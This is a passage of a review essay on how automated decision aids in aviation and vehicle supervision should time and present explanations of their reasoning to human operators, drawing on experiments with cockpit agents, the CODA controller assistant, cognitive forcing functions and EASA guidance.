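Every change to a display also has a drawback. With a fixed display, operators learn where to look and what a missing item means. A display that changes for reasons they can't see makes both harder to learn. The random mixing of displays in the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues may have caused a mild form of this problem.

In the two-vehicle task, a missing rain symbol can be the only sign that the Recommender has not accounted for rain on the route. If an adaptive display also hides symbols to reduce clutter, an operator who sees no rain symbol can't tell whether the Recommender accounted for the rain, which is what a supervisor most needs to check. An operator who wrongly assumes the display hid the symbol will accept bad advice, and one who wrongly assumes the Recommender left out the rain will reject good advice.

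The absence of a warning is also ambiguous when a system warns selectively. One participant in the experiment by Fukuchi and Yamada handed the first three images to the AI system, which got all three wrong. No confidence score appeared because the researchers had set the software to show scores on only about a fifth of images, so it would have been a mistake to take the lack of a warning as reassurance. The drone software also gave no warning the first time a participant relied on the drone in the storm, because it waited for a second instance.

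A workload trigger adds a problem, because it changes the display when the operator is busiest and therefore least likely to notice that information has disappeared. Operators who do notice have the extra task of working out why.

### A cockpit agent that explains its interventions

One remedy is for the system to explain its own changes. Axel Schulte's group in Munich tested this with a software agent that acts as an additional crew member in military helicopters whose crews also direct uncrewed aircraft. The agent identifies the crew's current and upcoming tasks, estimates their workload, and chooses how far to intervene (Brand and Schulte, 2021). Its interventions can shift tasks from the crew to the software, so this is adaptive automation with explanations added.

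In *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues (2018) worried that such interventions would keep crews from forming a stable picture of how the agent works. The agent may step in on one occasion and stay quiet on another that looks identical to the crew, because its estimate of their workload differs. The researchers therefore had the agent communicate more as a human colleague would and measured the effect of the additional information. Situation awareness improved, and the agent seemed more intelligent and more human-like.

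*Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment with similar results. It used the SAT model to design explanations for two kinds of support, managing the helicopter's systems and planning the mission. The explanations were meant to help crews perceive the agent's support, understand it and foresee what the agent would do next. Situation awareness and performance improved. Answers to the trust questions again suggested that the agent seemed more human, but that is little evidence of whether crews relied on it at the right times.

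These experiments support explaining an adaptive system's behaviour to the people who work with it. The reported benefit came from the explanations, so the experiments do not show that the adaptation itself helped. A crew whose agent always behaved the same way might have needed fewer explanations.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Vogl and colleagues, who conclude that Army aviators had better comprehension and projection without the panel that explained the software's handoffs. The extent of the conflict is unclear, because the average projection scores in the same report were better with the panel. The form of the explanation may also matter, since the aviators had to read a graph, whereas the helicopter agent communicated more like a crew member. When an agent intervenes because its crew are overloaded, a long explanation in either form could add to their workload and undo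 some of the relief.

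## At which phase of a task should the reasoning appear?

Organisations often automate part of a job because people have too much to do. If the system explains each action as it happens, reading the explanations uses up some of the time and attention that automation freed. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, therefore argues that some of the explaining should move to planning and training beforehand and to debriefing afterwards.

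Suppose automation saves an operator 20 seconds on each decision, but its explanation takes 15 seconds to read, so the operator gains only 5 seconds. If ten minutes of training cut the reading time to 3 seconds, the operator would save another 20 minutes over 100 decisions. The training might be worthwhile even if it took more than 20 minutes, because time usually matters less before take-off than in flight.

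Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, build on Miller's work and add two reasons of their own. Busy people have little capacity to learn how a system works, so an explanation they read during a crisis may not help them in the next one either. Some automated systems also act too fast for anyone to read an explanation first.

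Miller's premise holds better for some displays than for others. In experiments, displays that show more information have seldom raised workload, and moving a projected arrival time to a briefing would only give the operator more to work out. The argument is strongest for Level 2 information, the system's reasoning, which slowed the navigators tested by van de Merwe and colleagues.

### What an operator can learn beforehand

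A simple test for when to present an explanation is whether someone could have written it before the mission began. That is possible for rules, limits and a system's usual behavior, but not for a faulty sensor or a changed plan.

Barber and colleagues work on a system that defends air bases against small drones. In certain conditions it may act against a drone without an operator's approval, which can confuse operators who don't know the conditions. Instructors can teach the conditions in advance, but operators can learn only from the screen that a particular drone has just met them.

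Many explanations combine a rule with a current reading, as in "Turning back because fuel is below 30 per cent". An operator who already knows the rule needs only the reading, so training can shorten many explanations without replacing them. Training works less well for systems that choose their own methods. As Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Journey or the Destination*, people increasingly tell robots what to achieve rather than how to do it, which can lead to unexpected behaviour.

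Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared three ways of preparing people to work with an AI teammate. Sixty people, nearly all of whom had regularly played video games at some time, flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside another controlled by software. They had to identify targets and the weapons that hostile targets carried, and could lose health by flying too close. One group first read a six-page document on how the software chose its path and on its strengths and weaknesses, another had a practice round with it, and the third learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four four-minute rounds.

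Both prepared groups developed sophisticated strategies sooner than the third group, and those who had read the document were the quickest. But the document also made them cautious, which kept them from high scores. People who had practised took more risks and tried more ways of controlling the software, though they felt less sure of how it worked internally. In interviews, 23 participants said that understanding how the software made decisions had helped, and 13 valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses, such as its better resistance to weapons. Most found the two formulas behind its priorities too complex to use while playing.

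So preparation can help, but reading about a system and working with it teach different things. In the spacecraft simulation by Bahner and colleagues, too, warning students that the aid could miss faults helped them far less than seeing it miss them in training. Neither experiment compared preparation with giving people the same facts during the task, the comparison Miller's argument depends on.

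Bowers and colleagues also used software with fixed rules, which is the easiest kind to teach people about. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) warns that people will struggle to keep an accurate picture of a system that learns and changes. Last month's training may no longer describe the system, and an operator who relies on it could be worse off than one who knows nothing.

### One mission from planning to review

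Suppose an uncrewed aircraft spends three hours searching a coast while its operator also supervises two other aircraft. The table shows what the operator might need in each phase. The times are made up, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Phase | Time to read | Level 1: goals and actions | Level 2: reasoning | Level 3: projected outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 30 minutes | Search area, and what the aircraft may do without asking | How it weighs time against fuel, and which conditions it can't detect | Route, fuel at each stage, and what it will do if the plan fails |
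| Routine monitoring | A few seconds per glance | Current task and next turn | Only what differs from the plan | Fuel on return and finishing time |
| Anomaly | 30 seconds | "Turn back now" | The readings that prompted the proposal | What happens if the operator agrees, refuses or does nothing |
| Handover to another operator | 5 minutes | What the aircraft is doing, and who controls what | What has changed since planning, and why | The next decision and when it is due |
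| Review | An hour or more | Everything it did | The readings and rules it used at the time | What it predicted, beside what happened |

The anomaly is that two fuel gauges disagree. One shows enough fuel for another 50 minutes, the other shows enough for 20, and home is 18 minutes away. The aircraft has to turn back within 2 minutes if the lower reading is right, but can search for another 32 minutes if the higher one is.

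If the display showed only Levels 1 and 3, as Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent moments, the operator would see "Turn back now" and a forecast of landing with two minutes of fuel left. That forecast uses the lower gauge reading, so if that gauge is faulty, the forecast is wrong and the operator can't tell from the screen. The operator needs to see one piece of Level 2, the two gauge readings side by side.

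The operator can recall the rest of the reasoning from planning, when they learned that the aircraft always acts on the lower reading. But that was hours ago, and they may never have seen the rule in use. A reminder of a few words beside the gauges would take a second or two to read, and the operator wouldn't have to remember the rule.

A display that showed less as the mission went on would show too little at handover. The new operator may have had the same training as the one who is leaving, but knows nothing about the gauges and so needs more explanation. If the aircraft instead hands control to a person in an emergency, the five minutes are no longer available and the phase becomes another anomaly.

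Review comes too late to change the decision about fuel, but it can improve the next mission, for instance if mechanics find that the lower gauge was faulty and the next crew hears about it at planning. The record has to preserve the figures the aircraft used at the time, because corrected figures would make its proposal look senseless.

### A cockpit that followed the crew's task

A display can follow phases like these only if it receives a signal when one ends and the next begins. Two decades before he argued for moving explanations out of the task, Miller helped to build a cockpit that detected these changes automatically. He describes the project, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999). It was a five-year, $80 million US Army programme for a future attack and scout helicopter.

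Before take-off, designers turned the mission plan into a network of tasks, each with conditions that started and ended it. During the flight, software matched events and the pilots' actions against that network. Sensors can't detect small-arms fire, for example, but a pilot who swerves and swings a weapon round has probably encountered it. The software would then infer that the crew had left the task of flying to the target area and begun "actions on contact", the Army's term for responding to an enemy.

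The displays changed with the inferred task. On the way in, the map covered a wide area and showed routes and passage points. On contact, it zoomed in and replaced many of the navigation symbols with threats and their weapon ranges. If the crew decided to attack, the copilot's flight page might change to a weapons page. Most of this information helped the crew do the task rather than showing the software's reasoning, although one window explained a recommended combat position with scores on nine criteria.

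Four small buttons on each pilot's panel showed, in a few words of text, the software's estimate of the mission phase and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the software itself. The crew could tell from this text why the map had changed, and a pilot who disagreed with an estimate could press a button to correct it.

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews tested the associate in a full simulator after about 25 hours of training each. Each crew flew shorter scenarios and then four realistic missions of 1 to 1.5 hours, two with the associate and two without. The pilots' average NASA-TLX workload score was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a reliable difference. With the associate, they also rated themselves more effective at the main mission tasks by over half a point on a five-point scale, but their TLX ratings of their own performance did not reliably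 change.

The pilots said the software often recognised a contact when it should, but occasionally announced one when they meant to fly past. They tolerated these mistakes, and all eight left every display change on, although they could have switched any of them off. They rated the buttons "of considerable use" or slightly better. Miller suggests that the buttons, and the fact that pilots found the system predictable, may have made the mistakes easier to tolerate.

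These results do not show that a display that follows the task beats one that stays the same. Both versions had the same advanced sensors and weapons systems, but the associate also combined sensor data, assessed threats and suggested plans, any of which could have reduced the workload. The published results are all questionnaire answers, because the researchers were still analysing the performance data. The software inferred the crew's intentions for only one task, contact with the enemy, so the simulation was an easier test than a whole mission.

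The US research organisation MITRE (2017) still uses the idea in its slides on a "cognitive assistant" for pilots. The slides describe software that infers the phase of flight and the destination so that it can offer information when the pilot needs it, such as the radio frequency for an airport's recorded weather.

### What air traffic controllers asked for

The European project CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) offers the most detailed recent answer to the question of timing. Its assistant, whose mode-switching rules were described earlier, takes over minor tasks from controllers who guide aircraft between airports. This is adaptive automation, but much of Veyrié and colleagues' 2026 paper covers what the controller should see when a task passes between controller and assistant.

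The assistant has three modes. In Manual, it only watches and informs. In Proactive-Light, it proposes to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task and tells the controller, who has a short time to refuse. It may handle routine work, such as changing a transponder code (the number that identifies an aircraft on radar), but never anything that keeps aircraft apart. So it may suggest a change of speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to separate two aircraft.

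On the screen, each flight is a card in either the controller's column or the assistant's, beside a timeline of upcoming tasks. A card waiting for a decision sits between the columns. When a task is about to change hands, a short notice appears automatically, and the controller can open a panel for more. Veyrié and colleagues designed these explanations around five questions:

- What has changed?
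- Which flight or task does it affect?
- Why now?
- What happens if I do nothing?
- What can I do about it?

Only the third asks for reasoning, and the answer is brief, such as "predicted traffic and task load high". To keep such reasons simple, the designers reduced the 729 possible combinations of current and forecast traffic, workload and mental state to a small decision tree with at most four conditions on any path. Controllers could learn a tree of that size in training and then need only a few words at the moment of change, much as Miller proposes. But a separate threshold rule makes the actual switches, so a reason taken from the tree could be wrong when the two disagree. It would be safer to name the threshold that was crossed, which the design also allows.

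Between November 2023 and October 2024, the researchers discussed successive versions in three workshops at a French civil aviation school. Eight expert controllers took part, all of them instructors there with more than 15 years' experience, along with three student controllers and two engineering students. The experts had firm views on timing:

- **Time to refuse.** The prototype gave them 5 seconds, which one called "much too short". They thought 10 better and 15 better still, and wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started on it.
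- **Warning of a change.** They wanted to see mode changes on the timeline 5 or 6 minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan the traffic. Three minutes "becomes uncomfortable".
- **Amount of explanation.** They did not ask for more or longer explanations. They wanted to know what the assistant was doing and what its task codes meant, with the details available elsewhere on request.
- **Their own mental state.** A single word, "FATIGUE", was enough when it mattered. They thought that continuous detail would distract them.

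In SAT terms, the controllers wanted Level 1 all the time, Level 3 several minutes early, and most of Level 2 only on request. That makes sense for minor tasks, where a mistake seldom does much harm, but it would be riskier for decisions like the one about the fuel gauges.

These findings describe what controllers said they wanted, and Veyrié and colleagues say they did not measure the effect on workload, awareness or performance. All the timing figures come from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended. Fifteen seconds may be too short in heavy traffic, or longer than anyone needs.

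A separate, very small CODA experiment did measure performance. In March 2025, four controllers used a version of the system that handed whole flights, rather than single tasks, to the automation. They worked in a realistic simulation in Madrid, with traffic that built up, tailed off or came in sudden bursts. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to the controllers still learning the system and partly to their having to monitor the flights it was managing. This monitoring is another form of the burden Miller worries about, since it used up some of the effort the automation saved.

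To give the requested five minutes' warning of a change, the system has to forecast traffic, tasks and the controller's mental state. Bonelli reports that the experiment's forecasts of workload and fatigue were reasonably good, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and hardly changed over time. A timeline built on poor forecasts would show changes that never came, and controllers might plan around them.

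### Before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied the timing of explanations more directly in *Look Who's Talking Now*. They put 32 people in a simulated self-driving car under four conditions. The car explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained and then let the driver approve or refuse the action. People trusted the car more and liked it better when it explained itself before acting. Their anxiety and workload did not differ.

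In *Drivers' Age and Automated Vehicle Explanations*, Zhang, Yang and Robert (2021) used the same four conditions with 40 people in three age groups. Only some effects were common to all ages, so there may be no single best time to present the reasoning to everyone.

A warning before the car brakes gives people time to prepare, which an explanation afterwards can't do. But both studies measured how people felt about the car, not whether they noticed when it was wrong. A supervisor who hears a convincing reason before each action might trust the system more and check it less. The differences in timing were also small compared with the ones Miller has in mind, since every explanation came during the drive. The results favour explaining just before an action over explaining just after it, but they don't show whether a lesson the day before would have worked as well as either.

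### Phases against a constant display

Miller links his proposal to favourable findings on planning before missions and debriefing after them. These findings give some support for explaining at those times, but they do not show that operators who receive explanations then can manage with less information on the screen. Barber and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had not evaluated the effects of transparency outside the task, and they proposed an experiment to do so. The US Army researchers who recommended transparency in training and quieter periods had not tested their recommendation either. There are still very few published comparisons of a display that changes with the phase and one that stays the same.

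The proposed experiment would follow operators of the drone defence system through training and then repeated rounds of briefing, mission and debriefing. One group would get extra explanations in all four phases and another in none. Each of the other four groups would go without them in one phase. The most interesting group is the one without them during the mission. If it did as well as the group that had them throughout, on-screen explanations during the mission would add little for operators who received explanations in the other phases.

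However, the plan leaves out a group that receives explanations only during the mission, which is the most common arrangement. Without that group, the experiment could show that on-screen explanations are unnecessary after a good briefing, but not that moving them to the briefing works better than keeping them on the screen. The group with explanations in every phase would also receive the most information, so any advantage might come from the amount rather than the timing.

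The researchers also could not remove all information about the task, because, as Barber and colleagues note, operators need some of it just to do the task, such as what the system is doing and how far it has got. The experiment would therefore mainly vary explanations of the principles and methods behind the system's behaviour. These are the easiest to teach in advance, so a good result for briefings would provide little evidence about facts that nobody can know before take-off, such as a disagreement between two fuel gauges.

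## How can a design keep critical information from being hidden or missed?

When a display changes what it shows, an operator can miss a critical fact because the system hid it or because the operator had to request it and didn't. Designers can guard against the first problem by keeping a minimum set of information always visible and providing a manual override. For the second, they can add alerts, better labels and prompts, or make operators think before they accept any advice. Researchers have directly tested few of these safeguards, and most work only if the system or the operator has already detected a sign that something is wrong.

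### A minimum that stays on screen

The simplest safeguard is a list of items that the display always shows, regardless of estimated workload, mission phase or personal settings. If the system mistakes careful reading for overload, it can then hide only items that are not on the list.

A designer could decide what belongs there by asking whether an operator might accept bad advice if the item were missing, with no other way to find out. A disagreement between two fuel gauges meets this criterion. So do the symbols in the two-vehicle task that show which conditions the Recommender took into account, because nothing else on the screen gives that information. The fuel graph usually does not meet it on missions where fuel counts for only 10 per cent.

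A minimum can also make clear what a blank space means. If the display leaves a grey outline whenever it has to hide a rain symbol, a blank space always means that the Recommender didn't count any rain.

The vehicle experiments give some indirect support for keeping the minimum set of always-visible information small, since students caught about as many errors with the sparse display. But they are weak evidence about displays whose details would plainly expose a mistake. The main drawback of a minimum set is the space it takes up. Trainers, engineers and accident investigators will all want to add items, and if the list grows long enough, it becomes the permanent full display that the designer wanted to avoid.

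For information that isn't on the minimum list, an override lets the operator bring back an item the system hid or pin it so that it stays visible. The pin should hold until the operator releases it, because otherwise the system would hide the item again at the next high workload reading. The pilots in Miller's 1998 helicopter simulation left every automatic change on, which suggests that they found the changes acceptable, but not that they would have noticed a harmful one. An override can't replace the minimum list, because a busy operator may not notice that something is missing.

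### Alerts when something is unusual

A system can also show its reasoning without being asked when it is unsure of its advice or departs from the agreed plan. This gives the operator a reason to read the explanation, which a request button alone does not.

The computer can detect departures from a plan fairly easily because it holds both the planned route and the actual one. Uncertainty is harder to detect because the system needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for such an estimate in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. EASA also asks developers to build in checks that inputs stay within the limits for which they guarantee the system's performance, and that outputs stay within expected bounds.

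Experiments on showing an aid's confidence, several of which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, have had mixed results. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a graph of an aid's confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots were less prone to follow the aid uncritically than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with a middle grade, such as "potentially too high", had benefits over alarms with only two states. In work published between 2017 and 2021, Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. Showing them an aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage didn't help them use the aid better.

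The pilots' strategy shows why a warning that reports only low confidence can be of limited use. If advice marked as low-confidence is still right 60 per cent of the time, rejecting all of it discards six good recommendations for every four errors caught. A warning that names the source of the doubt, such as fog whose effect on speed is unknown, gives the operator something to check. Two earlier vehicle experiments combined this kind of information with a fuller display and found benefits such as operators accepting more correct advice, which is different from catching more errors.

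Every alert also interrupts the operator. Operators will learn to dismiss an alert that is often a false alarm, but a system that raises fewer alerts will miss more of the cases that matter.

### Helping operators know when to ask

If the reasoning stays behind a button, the button's label can at least indicate what is there. "Reasoning: 3 conditions counted, 1 new since planning" gives an operator more reason to click than "More information". The label takes up little space, but it must change only when something relevant changes, or people will stop reading it.

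A visible button doesn't ensure that people will see the information behind it. Almost a quarter of the students in the second on-demand experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues never used theirs. An informative label might work better, but that experiment had only a plain "yes" button.

Tatasciore and colleagues propose a difficulty indicator for future research. It would rate the difficulty of each mission, perhaps taking into account how well the operator had done on earlier missions manually. This would help people who misjudge the task or their own ability. In the vehicle task, the software could calculate a rough score from the weights and how many of the four map conditions lie on a vehicle's route.

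The idea is easy to test, but there are reasons to expect little from it. Students already asked more often on missions they found hard, so the indicator would help only where their own judgement was poor. An operator who sees a mission rated "easy" may also be less likely to check the advice than one who sees no rating, even when the advice is wrong. And supervisors whose system does nearly all the work will have little record of manual performance for the indicator to use.

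### Making people think before they accept advice

A stronger measure is to make some thinking compulsory. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions, a term from research on medical diagnosis. They analysed data from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and correctly identified the ingredient to remove on 75 per cent of questions.

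Two ordinary versions displayed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of them added a percentage for the system's confidence whenever it was unsure. The three forcing versions worked as follows:

- **On demand.** Participants saw neither the suggestion nor the explanation until they clicked a button.
- **Update.** They answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
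- **Wait.** They watched a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Each participant used two versions, with 12 scored questions on each. The table gives results for choosing which ingredient to remove, along with ratings on a five-point scale.

| | No AI | Ordinary versions | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
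| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance but did not improve people's overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that people caught more errors partly by rejecting more good advice. That trade-off could still be worthwhile for a supervisor whose job is to prevent rare, serious mistakes.

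Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The comparison between the two types of design supports this only for ratings of complexity, because the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. The other evidence is that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. The designs may not explain this correlation, since people who trust a system for any reason are more likely to follow its bad advice.

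They also conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Over-reliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent in the half of the sample who enjoy it more, and from 50 to 37 per cent in the other half, where the drop was not statistically reliable. But when the AI was wrong, both halves found the right ingredient more often, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively. The difference between the halves is therefore less clear than they conclude, although Cau and Spano's preliminary results from 2025 lend their conclusion some support.

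The on-demand version did not differ reliably from the other two forcing versions. This seems to conflict with the 2025 vehicle experiments, in which students who could request the reasoning did not reject wrong advice more often. The most likely explanation is that the meal experiment hid the advice itself. Participants had to look at the photograph first, and anyone who never clicked could match a bad suggestion only by coincidence. Students in the vehicle task always saw which plan the Recommender preferred, and only its reasons could stay hidden. Temporarily hiding the advice may therefore matter more than hiding the explanation.

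In later work, the forced pause that Srinivasan and Thomason tested in 2025 also reduced over-reliance.

### When there is no time to think first

A 30-second wait is longer than most vehicle missions. Even when there is time for it, a supervisor with three aircraft would neglect the other two during the wait or, more probably, turn to them and not think about the first decision at all. Asking operators for their own answer avoids idle waiting but takes effort, and hurried operators may just enter a guess.

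Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most effective cognitive forcing for the small fraction of cases where a model predicts that it would substantially improve the decision. The model would account for the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation to think. This would limit delays but also remove the safeguard when the AI is confidently wrong.

The consequences of a decision might be a better guide to whether a check should be compulsory. An aircraft can turn for home while its operator compares two fuel gauges, because turning back is easy to reverse. Releasing a weapon cannot be reversed, so a compulsory check is worth a delay if the situation allows one. If an action is both urgent and irreversible, the crew has to agree during planning what the system should do when nobody has time to check. Compulsory checks suit decisions that can wait or that allow a safe temporary action.

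### Errors that the system doesn't recognise

A system can alert people only to the anomalies it detects. Suppose the Recommender overlooks rain on the flying vehicle's route. Its other inputs are normal, its result is plausible and its confidence is high, so the checks in EASA's guidance might not raise an alarm. The full display then shows the vehicle's original travel time as if it were the final figure, while the map and a separate alert window still show the rain.

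Alerts may even make such errors harder to catch. In the earlier illustration, the recommender was wrong on 20 of 100 missions, and the operator caught 50 per cent of the errors with the sparse display and 80 per cent with the reasoning open. If the system detects 12 of the 20 errors and opens its reasoning for those, the operator catches an average of 9.6 of them and 4 of the other 8, for a total of 13.6. But the operator may start to assume that all is well when there is no alert. If the catch rate on those 8 falls from 50 to below 35 per cent, the operator catches fewer errors than someone without alerts who opens the reasoning on 41 missions at random.

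The table compares six displays by whether they would make an omission, in this case the missing rain, noticeable even if the system doesn't know about it.

| What the operator sees | How the omission appears | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | It doesn't | Redo the calculation |
| Advice and confidence | "Highly confident" | Redo the calculation, despite the reassurance |
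| Graph of the conditions counted | No rain symbol above the bar | Notice the gap and compare it with the map |
| List with an entry for every type of condition | "Rain: 0 minutes" | Remember or look up whether there is rain |
| Map that rings each condition counted | A rain symbol without a ring | Look at the map |
| Map first, advice after the operator's own answer | The two answers may differ | Work out an answer, then find out why they differ |

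Students in the vehicle experiments used versions of the first three. The list and the ringed map are untested here, but both make a missing item visible. The software needs only to report what it counted. If it also had the alerts in a form it could compare with that list, it could detect the omission itself. Designers should add that check wherever they can. The list is most useful when the contrary evidence is outside the computer, such as when a pilot radios that it is raining.

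Neither display covers everything. A list omits any hazard its designers never considered. The Recommender also sometimes accounts for a condition, such as rain, but misjudges the size of its effect. The rain then has both a symbol and a ring, so only comparing the numbers, say two minutes on the graph against six in the alerts window, would expose the mistake.

The meal experiment gives the best evidence on omissions, because Buçinca and colleagues designed every AI error to be an omission. The system failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, left it out of its list and suggested replacing something else, although the ingredient was still in the photograph. People picked it out 49 per cent of the time without the AI, but 8 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's list and suggestion from the start, about the same as choosing at random from the ten or so options.

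This is a strong argument for letting operators see the situation before they see the system's account of it. But forcing recovered less than half of the loss, so the order of presentation isn't a complete answer. Access to independent readings isn't one either, since students in the spacecraft simulation often followed a wrong diagnosis after opening every reading they needed. Practising with silent failures helped students in that simulation notice the next one.

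### A record for later review

Some errors will get past both the system and the operator. A record can't undo them, but it can reveal a fault before it causes another accident. EASA asks developers to provide the means to record the data needed to explain afterwards how a system behaved and interacted with its user. It distinguishes routine safety monitoring by the organisation that uses the system, continuing assessment by the developer, and official accident investigation. For accidents, the record should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and may need to include the user's conversations or images of their actions at the workstation.

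When a display varies, the record should also include what was on screen at each moment, what the system had hidden and why, and what the operator opened. Otherwise investigators can't tell whether an operator ignored a warning or never saw it. The same data would show whether operators tend to leave the system's reasoning closed when its advice is wrong.

Reviewers have to compare the log with an outside source, such as weather records, because a log of the Recommender's own inputs would also omit the rain that the Recommender missed. This comparison takes staff time, and operators may reasonably object to constant recording of what they look at and say.

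### What European aviation guidance asks for

EASA treats the timing and detail of explanations as design matters. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, proposes five attributes for assessing explanations given to pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. A request button could meet the timeliness standard only where the operator has time to press it and read the result. EASA also notes that a good explanation may lower trust, for example when it warns of a malfunction.

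EASA published the newest version of the guidance, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human is remote or absent, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators that September, EASA (2026) wrote that the "level of explanation should be fit for the safety and operational context", which leaves room for fixed, on-demand and adaptive designs. In the same paper, EASA lists alerting, override and recovery as parts of a workable human role, and suggests that regulators ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. A design that relies on a pilot to request an explanation during an engine failure would have trouble passing that test.

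EASA's concept papers are non-binding guidance, but the agency is basing its rulemaking on Issue 02. It published a first set of proposed specifications in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal, applying the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

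Older rules already cover part of the problem in cockpits. The certification specifications for large aeroplanes require manufacturers to design flight decks that prevent crew errors as far as possible and help crews manage the errors that still occur. However, EASA notes that the European regulation on air traffic management does not require human factors to be considered when designing equipment, so the designers of a controller's assistant have fewer rules to follow than the designers of a cockpit display.
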